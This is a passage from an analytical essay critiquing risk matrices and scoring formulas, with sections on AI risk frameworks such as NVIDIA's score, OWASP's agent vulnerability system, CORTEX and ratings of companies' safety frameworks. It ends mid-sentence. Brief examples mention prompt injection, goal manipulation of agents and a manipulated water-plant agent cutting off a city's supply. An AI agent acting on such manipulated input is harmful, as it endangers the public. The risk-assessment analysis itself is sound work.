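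The demand for precise statements has some experimental support. Budescu's Illinois volunteers gave "likely" higher values in a sentence about the vague category of "most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a specific rise in sea level, although the two sentences also differed in other ways. Talbot also expects independent teams with good definitions to reach similar or even identical ratings, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Even when definitions were printed beside the words, 41% of estimates fell outside the official meaning, and Ball and Watt's assessors still disagreed after they had had time to think.

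Some of his replies to Cox are overstated. He says no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, but adding the ratings on a five-by-five grid with tenfold steps is sure to order about 61% of evenly spread pairs correctly if assessors choose the right categories. He also says multiplying the ratings would give the same priorities as adding them, but the two methods ranked the blood-transfusion infections differently.

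He is more convincing when he says that it hardly matters whether a risk is third or fourth on a list if both will get attention. That supports using a matrix to screen risks, although many risks crowd close to the cutoff.

The benefits he lists depend on the scores to different degrees:

| Benefit | Needs ratings on each factor? | Needs a combined score or colour? |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing what could go wrong | No | No |
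| Keeping a workshop on track | No, a fixed list of questions would do | No |
| Showing where people disagree | Yes, or numerical estimates | No |
| Displaying many risks on one page | Yes, or numerical estimates | No |
| Setting priorities consistently | Yes, or numerical estimates | Yes, or another way to rank |
| Picking out the largest risks | Yes, or numerical estimates | Yes, or another way to rank |

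Talbot's example illustrates the top row. A team assessing a leaking pipe that makes a kitchen floor slippery first rates a minor injury "Unlikely". The members then check the incident reports and find that such accidents have happened more than seven times in ten years, so they change this to "Possible". They also realise that an internal committee would investigate an injury, so they raise the consequence rating. The overall rating goes from Very Low to Low. The team made its useful discoveries by checking the records and talking, and Talbot adds that the cost of a plumber is probably insignificant. The team could have decided to fix the pipe without a score.

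A risk matrix can reveal disagreement, but only if people rate the risk separately before they discuss it. If one colleague rates the likelihood of a power failure as 2 and another rates it as 4, they have a reason to compare what they know. Nobody can see that disagreement later if the group settles on a 3 together or the register records only the average. Multiplying the ratings can also hide disagreement, because someone who rates likelihood as 2 and impact as 4 gets the same score of 8 as someone who rates likelihood as 4 and impact as 2.

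Someone who chooses a category defined as 5% to 25% has already made a numerical estimate, and writing that range down takes no more data than writing a 4. This weakens the remaining argument for matrices, which Wall also reports, that they suit settings with little data. Many people also dislike giving numbers that seem more exact than their knowledge, but they can write a wider range, such as 10% to 40%, if that is what they believe.

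Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that labels such as 625 could make a rough judgement look precise. They consider vague words the greater danger, and cite intelligence analysts who used "serious possibility" for odds that ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

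## Scoring formulas in AI risk frameworks

AI developers and security teams also combine ratings into scores, for practical reasons. Many kinds of AI failure have too short a record to estimate how often they occur. Companies also have to decide quickly about new products, and may want to compare hazards as different as biased lending and help with a cyberattack. The chip maker NVIDIA uses a formula with five ratings. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has one for AI agents that uses ten. A group of academics has proposed another, CORTEX, which adds simulation.

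### NVIDIA's 64-point score

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the method that NVIDIA has applied to its AI products since August 2025. Engineers give each hazard five ratings and combine them:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The first bracket represents severity. The second represents how easily people can notice or foresee the hazard.

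| Rating | Values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

A hazard scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 if it has the lowest value on every line and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 if it has the highest. The formula resembles the risk priority number, but it uses sums instead of single ratings for severity and detection.

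None of the five ratings measures how many people a hazard harms, or how badly. Suppose one AI system recommends a wrong dose that kills a patient, and another helps an attacker poison a reservoir and kill a thousand people. Both harms are permanent, so if the hazards match on the other four ratings, they get the same score. A fault that permanently deletes someone's holiday photographs could get that score too. The predictability rating has a level called "localised", but this more likely describes where a fault will turn up than how few people it affects, because the other levels are "uniform" and "random".

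The omission may matter less for ordinary products. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that NVIDIA's framework emphasises domain-specific risks instead of focusing only on catastrophes. But Simkin and colleagues also list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the hazards of the most capable models, and people fear those mainly because of the number of possible victims.

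NVIDIA's template for recording an analysis gives disinformation caused by adversarial prompts a score of 49, which no combination of values in the table can produce. Each bracket can equal only 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, so a hazard with a frequency of 3 scores at most 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. With a frequency of 4, the brackets would have to multiply to 12.25, but their two highest products are 12 and 16. The possible scores therefore jump from 48 to 64. The 324 combinations of ratings produce 36 different scores.

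The 49 may be an error for 48. An intermittent, instantaneous, latent and random hazard of high probability scores 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48. The template lists three controls, which make the hazard less likely, slower to develop and easier to detect, and it gives a remaining risk of 5. The hazard would score 5 if the controls made it very unlikely, rapid and easily detectable, since 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5. The score falls by about 90%, but the size of the fall depends on the numbers chosen for the levels. Moving from high to very low probability always divides the score by four, whether the filter on harmful prompts stops nine in ten of them or 9,999 in 10,000.

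The choice of numbers can also determine which of two hazards ranks higher. A frequent hazard with the lowest value on everything else scores 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4. A very unlikely hazard that is permanent, rapid, hard to detect and localised scores 1 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 0.5) = 4.5, so it ranks higher. If the values 0.5, 1 and 2 become 1, 2 and 3, the levels stay in the same order, but the frequent hazard now ranks higher, with 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 against 1 × 5 × 3 = 15. Permanent harm counts four times as much as transient harm under the original numbers and three times as much under the new ones, and the words "permanent" and "transient" give no basis for either ratio.

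Simkin and colleagues say the purpose of the formula is to make risks comparable. They consider methods for assessing safety and security mature, but NVIDIA also wanted to compare those risks directly with risks to its other principles for trustworthy AI. They think the exact amount of each risk offers little insight, while relative levels across models and kinds of risk are far more valuable and help engineers make trade-offs. Ranking risks is a reasonable aim and is less demanding than measuring the amount of harm, but the ranking still has to be right, and it can depend on arbitrary numbers.

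The score is more reliable for tracking a single hazard. If a control lowers one rating and raises none, an engineer can trust the direction of the change in the score. But she can't use the scores to decide whether a little more privacy risk is worth accepting in exchange for less discrimination.

NVIDIA uses a sounder rule before its detailed assessment. It places each model in one of five categories according to the highest of three levels, which rate the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy. Object detection is level 1 as a capability, but healthcare is level 3 as a use, so a model that detects surgical instruments goes in category 3 or higher. Category 4 requires approval from the head of a business unit, and category 5 from an independent committee. Taking the highest level uses only the order of the levels, so renumbering all three lists in the same way would not move any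 model to a different category. NVIDIA still has to decide that healthcare belongs at the same level as, for example, molecule discovery, but anyone can see that judgement in the table and dispute it. The rule is also quick to apply, which suits an initial screening.

### AIVSS, a score for AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal by planning steps and carrying them out with tools, such as an email account or a database. OWASP rates security flaws in agents with its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026).

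The calculation starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams widely use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. For the base score, an assessor records how an attacker could reach the system, how complex the attack would be, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to take part. The assessor then rates the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and of others connected to it.

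OWASP argues that the same flaw can do more harm in an agent. A flaw that lets an attacker query a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool. It is worse in an agent that can read the data, interpret them and email them to a competitor. The assessor therefore rates ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full):

- autonomy
- access to tools
- control through natural language
- use of context
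- variable behaviour
- opacity
- lasting memory
- changing identity
- interaction with other agents
- self-modification

Two formulas turn these ratings into a score:

uplift = (10 − base) × (sum of the ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if nobody has reported one. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The resulting score is rated Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0 up.

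In one of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's supply. The base score is 6.9 and the factors add up to 7.5. With a threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 2.3. Without effective safeguards, the final score is 9.2, so the agent's powers raise the flaw's rating from Medium to Critical.

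OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not interval data, so a step from 5 to 6 does not represent the same difference in harm as a step from 9 to 10. It tells users not to average the scores of several flaws, because the average of ordinal values has "no meaningful interpretation". Yet the AIVSS formula itself averages ten ordinal ratings, then multiplies the result by the gap between the base score and 10.

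The value for "partial" matters most here. For lasting memory, "partial" means an agent remembers only the current session, and "full" means it keeps memories across sessions. For autonomy, "partial" means it acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks. Nobody has shown that either partial condition adds half as much risk as the full version. The next table gives scores with "partial" worth 0.5 and 0.3. The first two rows are hypothetical flaws with both multipliers at 1, and the others are OWASP's examples, which use its threat multiplier of 0.97.

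| Flaw | Base score | Full factors | Partial factors | Score if partial is 0.5 | Score if partial is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine partial factors | 5.0 | 0 | 9 | 7.3 High | 6.4 Medium |
| Four full factors | 5.0 | 4 | 0 | 7.0 High | 7.0 High |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 6 | 4 | 9.4 Critical | 9.1 Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7 | 1 | 9.3 Critical | 9.2 Critical |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6 | 1 | 7.1 High | 6.9 Medium |

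For the first flaw, the factors add up to 4.5, so the score is 5 + 5 × 0.45 = 7.25, which rounds to 7.3. With "partial" at 0.3, the factors add up to 2.7 and the score falls to 6.35, which rounds to 6.4. The flaw drops a severity band and now ranks below the one with four full factors. The first flaw scores higher only if "partial" is worth more than 4/9, or about 0.44.

The effect on OWASP's own examples is smaller. Of its ten scenarios, only goal manipulation changes band. Cascading failures and impersonation swap ranks within their band, but OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal. Most ratings in these scenarios are full, so the value assigned to "partial" has little effect on the scores. Agents with tighter limits would presumably have more partial ratings and therefore less stable scores.

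Reading the scores by band doesn't remove the problem. OWASP treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent but the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful, because it crosses a band boundary. By the same rule, 7.0 is equivalent to 8.9 but not to 6.9.

The way the formula combines its parts causes other faults. If all ten factors are full and attackers already exploit the flaw, the uplift raises any base score to 10, so without safeguards even a trivial flaw in such an agent scores the same as the most severe. Strong safeguards limit even the worst flaw to 6.7, which is Medium. OWASP describes the base score as a floor, but its example of an agent that misuses tools has a base score of 9.4 and would score only 6.6 with strong safeguards. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier for strong safeguards provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

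The formula also shapes OWASP's advice on what to fix. When the uplift is much larger than the base score, as in goal manipulation, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, because patching the flaw alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". This is true of the score, which would still be about 6.3 (10 × 0.65 × 0.97) if a patch cut the base score from 2.1 to 0 and the other ratings stayed the same. But a flaw that can do no damage poses no risk, and the formula rates it Medium only because it adds points for the agent's features instead of using them to scale up the harm. Restricting an agent may well be the better remedy for manipulation through language, which is hard to patch, but the case for it has to rest on evidence about attacks and safeguards, because the formula leads to that advice either way.

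There is little outside evidence that the scores put risks in the right order. In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors to rank the ten kinds of risk. They ranked access control violations first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. In the worked examples, interaction with critical systems has the seventh-highest score and goal manipulation has the lowest. This is a weak test, because the contributors ranked whole categories and each example's score covers only one scenario. The average ratings were also close together, spread over only 31% of the available range. Still, OWASP describes the survey as an external validation signal, and its results for these two risks don't support the scores.

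The ten factors are a good checklist for developers, who can use them to ask whether an agent needs permanent memory or the power to act without approval. If a developer removes one of these capabilities and changes nothing else, the score falls regardless of the value assigned to "partial", as long as the base score is below 10. AIVSS is therefore suitable for comparing two designs of the same agent. It is less suitable for deciding which of two unrelated flaws to fix first, and a cut-off of 7.0 alone would be a poor rule for deciding whether to release a product. OWASP's release process combines the score with a committee's judgement, and its team is also developing a method based on decision trees.

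### CORTEX and simulated scores

A designer might hope to deal with doubtful ratings by varying them at random and reporting the spread of results. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, do this for 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, from prompt injection to leaks of personal data. They base likelihood on how often each group appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and rate both likelihood (L) and impact (I) from 0 to 5. A curve then converts the product:

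U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

The final score is a weighted sum of U and five modifiers, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

C stands for the sensitivity of the setting, G for the level of regulation and oversight, T for technical exposure, E for exposure to the public, and R for the risk that remains after safeguards. A score of 0.70 or more is High, and 0.85 or more is Critical.

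The curve flattens differences among high-risk combinations, although Muhammad and colleagues say it amplifies high-risk combinations more than low-risk ones. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds 0.04. The curve also leaves the order unchanged, since U always rises with L × I. For a general-purpose chatbot, the modifiers are the same for all 29 groups and add 0.4375 to every score. The groups therefore rank as they would by likelihood times impact alone, with all the scores compressed into the range 0.438 to 0.770.

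The simulation takes ten of the groups and draws likelihood and impact at random from within 10% of their ranks. It also varies the modifiers slightly. These are the results for four of them:

| Vulnerability | L | I | Plain score | Simulated median | Simulated 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 5 | 5 | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.783 |
| Leaks of personal data | 4 | 5 | 0.756 | 0.755 | 0.770 |
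| Lack of monitoring | 1 | 3 | 0.543 | 0.543 | 0.555 |
| Feedback loop abuse | 0 | 4 | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.453 |

All ten medians are within 0.004 of the plain scores because Muhammad and colleagues chose a narrow range for each rank. They take the close match as confirmation that the model produces a stable estimate. But a rank of 4 varies only between 3.6 and 4.4, never reaching 3 or 5, so the simulation doesn't account for an assessor choosing the wrong category. If lack of monitoring had a likelihood of 2 instead of 1, its score would be 0.617, far above the simulated 90th percentile of 0.555.

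A wider range would give a more realistic spread, but the scores would still depend on how the ranks are numbered. CORTEX rates attacks through the software supply chain 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and insecure interfaces 3 for both, the same ratings as risks A and B in the recoding argument. Supply-chain attacks come first, by 0.682 to 0.669, but they would come second if the levels were numbered 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. A simulation that varied the new numbers by 10% would produce a narrow spread around each new score, and the new order would look just as stable as the old one. Random draws can show how uncertainty about a probability or a loss affects a result, but not how far apart two ranks are.

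The likelihood ranks lose information about incident counts before the simulation starts. Toxic or misleading outputs account for 66 incidents and prompt injection for 42, but both have a likelihood of 5. Deepfakes, with 25 incidents, have a likelihood of 4, while cultural bias in training, with 24, has a 3. Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) and reinforcement misalignment (a model learning to pursue the wrong objective) each have 12 incidents, but model extraction has a likelihood of 2 and reinforcement misalignment has a 1. If reinforcement misalignment also had a likelihood of 2, its score would rise from 0.595 to 0.682, above model extraction's 0.617.

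CORTEX gives feedback loop abuse a likelihood of 0, although it appears in three incidents. Multiplying by zero removes its impact of 4, so it ties with misleading interfaces, which have an impact of 2. Both score 0.438, all of it from the modifiers. In public facial recognition, where the default modifiers are higher, a vulnerability with a likelihood of zero would score 0.595, more than the 0.589 for a vulnerability in an internal research model rated 3 for both likelihood and impact. An expected loss would be zero in any setting if the likelihood were really zero.

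Muhammad and colleagues report a result that contradicts the formula. They write that lowering R from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score for lack of monitoring by 0.02 to 0.03. Since R has a weight of +0.15, that change must lower the score by 0.0075. They appear to treat a low R as a sign of weak safeguards here, although they define R as the amount of risk left over.

CORTEX acknowledges that incident databases suffer from underreporting and from bias between regions and sectors, that impact ratings depend heavily on expert judgement, and that its method doesn't formally carry the uncertainty in subjective modifiers through the whole calculation. It aims for a method that auditors can reproduce, and presents the basic scorecard as a first pass for finding groups of vulnerabilities that need attention. The third decimal place of the composite score doesn't help with that, but the list of 29 groups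 and the incident counts could, as long as users remember that the counts measure reports and not harms.

### Ratings of companies' safety frameworks

Researchers also use scores to rank the companies that build AI. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI, graded each framework on 65 criteria and added up the weighted grades. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

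These percentages describe written commitments, not the chance that a company will cause harm. Stelling and colleagues list as a limitation that documents may not reflect practice. Adding is also more defensible here than in a risk score because, as with university marks, nobody claims that the total approximates a real quantity such as expected loss.

But the order of companies can still depend on the numbers assigned to the grades. On the criterion of having an executive in charge of risk, Anthropic got 75% for documenting such a role in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a similar role without a detailed description. Suppose two companies are graded on five equally weighted criteria. The first gets 75% on one criterion and nothing on the rest, for an average of 15%. The second gets 25% on four criteria and nothing on the fifth, for an average of 20%. If a brief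 mention were worth 15% instead of 25%, the second company's average would be 12%, and it would rank below the first. Whether many vague commitments are better than one detailed one is a matter of judgement, and readers can't see that judgement in the average alone.

A weighted sum also lets a strength make up for any weakness. A company could score enough points for transparency to offset having no plan to pause development, even if a reader considers such a plan essential. Different weights would suit different readers, since an investor may care most about legal exposure and a regulator about whether outsiders can verify a promise.

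Stelling and colleagues calculate a "peer ceiling" of 54% by taking the best grade that any company achieved on each criterion. They describe this as triple the median, but that comparison requires a ratio scale, which graded criteria don't provide. The ceiling does support the more modest conclusion that stronger commitments are feasible, because some company has already made each of them. Anthropic ranks first but scores 20 points below the ceiling, so it doesn't have the best grade on every criterion.

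The separate grades are more informative than the totals. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most scored close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 grades, so companies can see what they lack and readers can dispute a grade. They hope that public comparison will put pressure on companies to improve. A ranking probably attracts more attention than 780 explanations, which is a fair reason to publish totals, provided nobody treats a difference of a few points as proof that one framework is better. Other groups publish similar ratings, including the Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six domains.

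### What the EU Code of Practice accepts

The law gives some of these assessments more weight. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to submit frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code also says how they may express their estimates of risk. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, it accepts a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's examples differ greatly in how much they tell a regulator:

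| Format | Example in the Code | Can a reader work out limits for the expected loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" | No |
| Qualitative matrix | probability unlikely, impact high | Only if the company defines both words numerically |
| Quantitative matrix | X–Y% and X–Y euros of damage | Yes |

Suppose a company estimates a 1% to 5% chance that its model will contribute to a major cyberattack within a year, and average damage of €10 million to €50 million if that happens. The expected loss is then between €100,000 and €2.5 million. The range is wide, but a regulator can check whether it overlaps with another company's range. If both companies just write "moderate", the regulator can't tell whether their estimates overlap.

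Vague formats also make it hard to apply another of the Code's requirements, that companies decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and include a safety margin. The margin allows for changes such as a model becoming more capable after its assessment or users getting around its safeguards. With numbers, a company can set a limit of 1% and act when its estimate reaches 0.3%. If the limit is "high", the only margin is to act at "moderate", and nobody can tell how much protection that provides.

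The Code is flexible for a good reason. In a review from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ziosi and colleagues point out that some harms, such as discrimination and human rights violations, are hard to estimate clearly, even qualitatively. For others, such as losing control of an AI system, there are no relevant historical data. A rule that accepted only probabilities and sums of money might lead companies to omit these risks or invent figures.

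The review accepts that numbers are easier to compare and combine, but warns that they can mislead by compressing uncertainty and giving a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different domains or allocate resources. This warning applies to the main uses of these tools, since NVIDIA designed its formula to compare different kinds of risk and OWASP intends its scores to set priorities for repairs.

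Ziosi and colleagues are also concerned that a single score may cover many different events. An AI-related risk may involve several scenarios that affect each other, with none dominant. In their cybercrime example, AI helps criminals collect email addresses, write malware and compose convincing messages, which can increase both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. A single "high" rating doesn't show which of these steps a safeguard would block. The review says that companies lack specific guidance on presenting such estimates without "premature closure around simplified risk scores", and it lists this as an open problem without proposing an answer.

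A regulator could reduce the problem by asking for the reasoning behind each estimate, without changing the accepted formats. A company that reports "critical" could add the scenario it had in mind, its ratings for each factor, what each level means and a numerical range wherever it has one. The regulator could then use the word to sort documents and base decisions on the details. This would take more time than choosing a word from a list, but a company that has assessed a risk properly should already have most of the information.

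## Methods that avoid multiplying ordinal scores

An assessor can use several methods instead of multiplying ranks. Those that remove more flaws require more input from the assessor. The simplest use only the ranks already assigned, while others require probabilities for defined outcomes, a range for each factor, or a model of how the harm would occur.

### Sorting by dominance

In dominance sorting, the assessor places one risk above another only if it dominates the other, and she leaves all other pairs unranked. A small hospital register might look like this:

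| Risk | Consequence | Likelihood | Product | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen supply fails | 5 | 1 | 5 | None |
| Patient gets the wrong drug | 4 | 2 | 8 | None |
| Wet floor | 3 | 3 | 9 | None |
| Equipment theft | 2 | 4 | 8 | None |
| Lift breaks down | 2 | 3 | 6 | Wet floor, equipment theft |
| Leaflets run out | 1 | 4 | 4 | Equipment theft |

Multiplying the scores ranks the wet floor first and the oxygen failure fifth, below the broken lift. Dominance sorting puts the top four risks in one unranked group. The lift and the leaflets each rank below at least one of those four. A manager who needs to choose among the four has to find out more about them.

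How far this narrows a list depends on how the register's ratings are distributed. If 30 risks have independent, evenly spread ratings on two five-level scales, on average only about two of them are not dominated by another risk. If the two ratings of every risk add up to 6, as they do for the top four here, no risk dominates any other and all 30 stay unranked.

Renumbering the levels cannot change the result of dominance sorting, so this method removes the recoding problem. Coarse categories remain a problem, because a dominant risk can still be the smaller one, as the warehouse theft was. An assessor whose categories have numerical limits can guard against that by requiring a higher rating on both factors, but that rule would leave all six hospital risks unranked. Dominance sorting also does not address dependence between factors or the choice of which outcome to rate.

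### Decision trees

Security teams may face thousands of software flaws and need an instruction for each, which dominance sorting cannot give. Carnegie Mellon University and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) for this purpose. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes CISA's version as a tree with four decision points. The analyst answers one question at each point, and the last answer leads to one of four labels, each of which recommends an action. SSVC produces no numerical score.

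The questions are whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much it would harm the organisation's mission and the public. The labels run from "Track" (keep watching) to "Act" (fix as soon as possible). The questions have three, two, two and three possible answers respectively, so the tree has 36 routes, and its designers had to choose a label for each.

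Like the lookup table in the US military standard, a tree gives the same result however its categories are numbered. It also lets a designer treat each combination of factors separately, for example by making public harm count for more once attackers have started to exploit a flaw. Anyone can check a tree for one kind of mistake by looking for a route that gets a less urgent label than another route, despite being at least as bad on every factor.

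Different organisations can use different trees. According to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), suppliers who write a patch consider factors such as technical impact and public safety, while organisations that install it consider how exposed their own systems are. The same study warns that people can interpret the questions subjectively. Answering them by hand also takes time, which *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) identifies as a problem for organisations with thousands of vulnerabilities. The tree doesn't rank flaws that share a label, and its quality depends on the 36 judgements behind it.

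### Warning levels from probabilities

A forecaster who can give probabilities for defined events doesn't need to rate likelihood and severity separately. In Taggart and Wilke's framework for weather warnings, the forecaster fills in one cell in each column of the matrix instead of choosing a single cell for the whole hazard.

The first example is a service that warns of heavy rain in Sydney. The severity categories are more than 100 mm, 150 mm and 200 mm of rain in 24 hours. The likelihood categories are unlikely (below 10%), possible (10% to 40%), likely (40% to 70%) and very likely. A forecaster who gives a 66% chance of more than 100 mm marks "likely" in that column and "possible" in the other two. She then issues the highest warning level among the three marked cells, which is Orange.

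The severity categories are nested, so a day with 210 mm of rain counts in all three. Taggart and Wilke show that if the moderate, severe and extreme categories didn't overlap, a forecast of 9% for each would produce no warning, because every figure is below 10%. A forecast of 11% for moderate and zero for the others would produce a Yellow Warning, even though the first forecast gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain and the second only 11%. With nested categories, the 27% counts as "possible", so the first forecast also leads to at least a Yellow Warning.

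The probability that should trigger a warning depends on the cost of mistakes. If a missed event is k times as bad as a false alarm, and the chance of the event is q, then warning has an average cost of 1 − q and staying silent has an average cost of kq. Warning is cheaper when q is above 1/(1 + k). Taggart and Wilke apply this rule to an imaginary town on a river:

| River height | Effect | A miss compared with a false alarm | Warn from | Level |
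|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | A causeway floods | Equally bad | 50% | Yellow |
| 4 m | The primary school closes | 3 times as bad | 25% | Orange |
| 6 m | Water cuts off a third of the town | 4 times as bad | 20% | Red |

The same thresholds make it possible to score forecasts against what happens. At a threshold p, a false alarm costs p points, a miss costs 1 − p, and a correct call costs nothing. If the forecaster believes the chance is q, she expects to lose (1 − q)p by forecasting above the threshold and q(1 − p) by forecasting below it. The difference is

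(1 − q)p − q(1 − p) = p − q,

so forecasting above the threshold costs less exactly when q is greater than p. She therefore gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes.

The town also gives Yellow, Orange and Red warnings weights of 1, 3 and 10 to reflect how much each level matters. Suppose the river reaches 4.5 metres. A forecaster who issued only a Yellow Warning missed the 4-metre event and loses 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 points. One who forecast a level above all three thresholds and issued a Red Warning loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 points for the false alarm at 6 metres. To tell which of them forecasts better, the town has to compare their average scores over many floods.

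This framework removes the multiplication and replaces the single rated outcome with several points on the loss exceedance curve. Each probability refers to an actual event, such as the river passing 4 metres, so the forecaster has no separate factors whose dependence she could overlook. Boundary jumps remain, since 39% and 40% fall in different categories. The scoring also needs frequent events and clear definitions. The UK Met Office has found it difficult to check its own matrix-based warnings objectively, and a firm that expects one serious fire a century would wait far too long for a useful score.

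### Ranges in place of ranks

Many organisations have no forecasting system, but an assessor can still write down a range for each factor. Suppose a warehouse firm expects about 30 delivery errors and about 30 computer outages next year, at about £3,000 each. On its five-by-five matrix, both hazards rate 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, so they tie at 8. The firm has years of records on delivery errors but has just replaced its computers. For each factor, the assessor gives a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value:

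| Hazard | Events next year | Average cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery errors | 20 to 45 | £2,000 to £4,500 |
| Computer outages | 6 to 150 | £600 to £15,000 |

If each factor is lognormal, like those of the power cut, a 90% interval covers 3.29 standard deviations of its logarithm. An interval from a to b therefore gives the logarithm a centre and a standard deviation of

μ = (ln a + ln b) / 2 and σ = (ln b − ln a) / 3.29.

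The year's loss is the number of events times their average cost. If the factors are independent, its logarithm has centre M = μ₁ + μ₂ and variance S² = σ₁² + σ₂². Then

expected loss = e^(M + S²/2)

chance of losing more than t = 1 − Φ((ln t − M) / S),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. For the outages, each σ is 0.98, M is ln 90,000 and S is 1.38. A spreadsheet does the rest:

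| Result for the year | Delivery errors | Computer outages |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | £90,000 | £90,000 |
| Expected loss | £96,000 | £234,000 |
| Chance of losing over £50,000 | 95% | 66% |
| Chance of losing over £500,000 | Under 1 in a million | 11% |

The hazards that tied on the matrix now look very different. Delivery errors are a predictable cost that the firm can budget for. The outages may well cost less, but they could also cost more than five times the median.

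The factors may depend on each other. For example, a fault that causes many outages might also make each one harder to repair. If the logarithms have correlation r, the variance S² gains the term 2rσ₁σ₂. With r at 0.5, the expected loss from outages rises to £378,000 and the chance of losing over £500,000 rises to 16%. With r at −0.5, they fall to £145,000 and 4%. The expected loss from delivery errors stays between £93,000 and £99,000 in both cases, so the assessor needs to investigate dependence only for the outages.

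Ranges avoid ordinal arithmetic and category limits, and they keep the spread of outcomes. They also show how much the results could change because of dependence, although the assessor still has to estimate the dependence itself. But the results rely on the lognormal shape and on her ability to judge her own uncertainty.

### Probability bands for AI

For many AI hazards, an assessor has no record from which to estimate a range. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) provides standard likelihood and severity bands for these cases. It builds on a method used in nuclear power and aerospace, in which analysts break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. Almost every likelihood band covers a factor of ten. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents for money, jobs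 and the environment.

An assessor might put the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 50%, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists at 2%, and the chance that misuse causes the harm at 5%. Multiplying gives 1 in 2,000, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The product is valid because the numbers are probabilities and each is conditional on the step before. The assessor also records her evidence and assumptions. In a team, members estimate separately, compare their reasons where their estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion.

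In the last step, Wisakanto and colleagues use a lookup table to turn each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. By the table's limits, level 4 includes risks with anything from 0.01 to 350 expected deaths, so the table, like a risk matrix, can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A 2% chance of 25 deaths gets level 5, while a 1 in 20,000 chance of 3 million deaths gets level 4, although its expected number of deaths is 300 times as high. An assessor can avoid this by reporting the two bands without the level.

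Some examples meant to help assessors choose a band are also wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues give rolling a double six three times in a row as an example of an event with a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the true chance is 1 in 46,656.

### Scenario models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime leaves more data than most AI hazards, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use it to estimate damage in dollars. They model nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each one,

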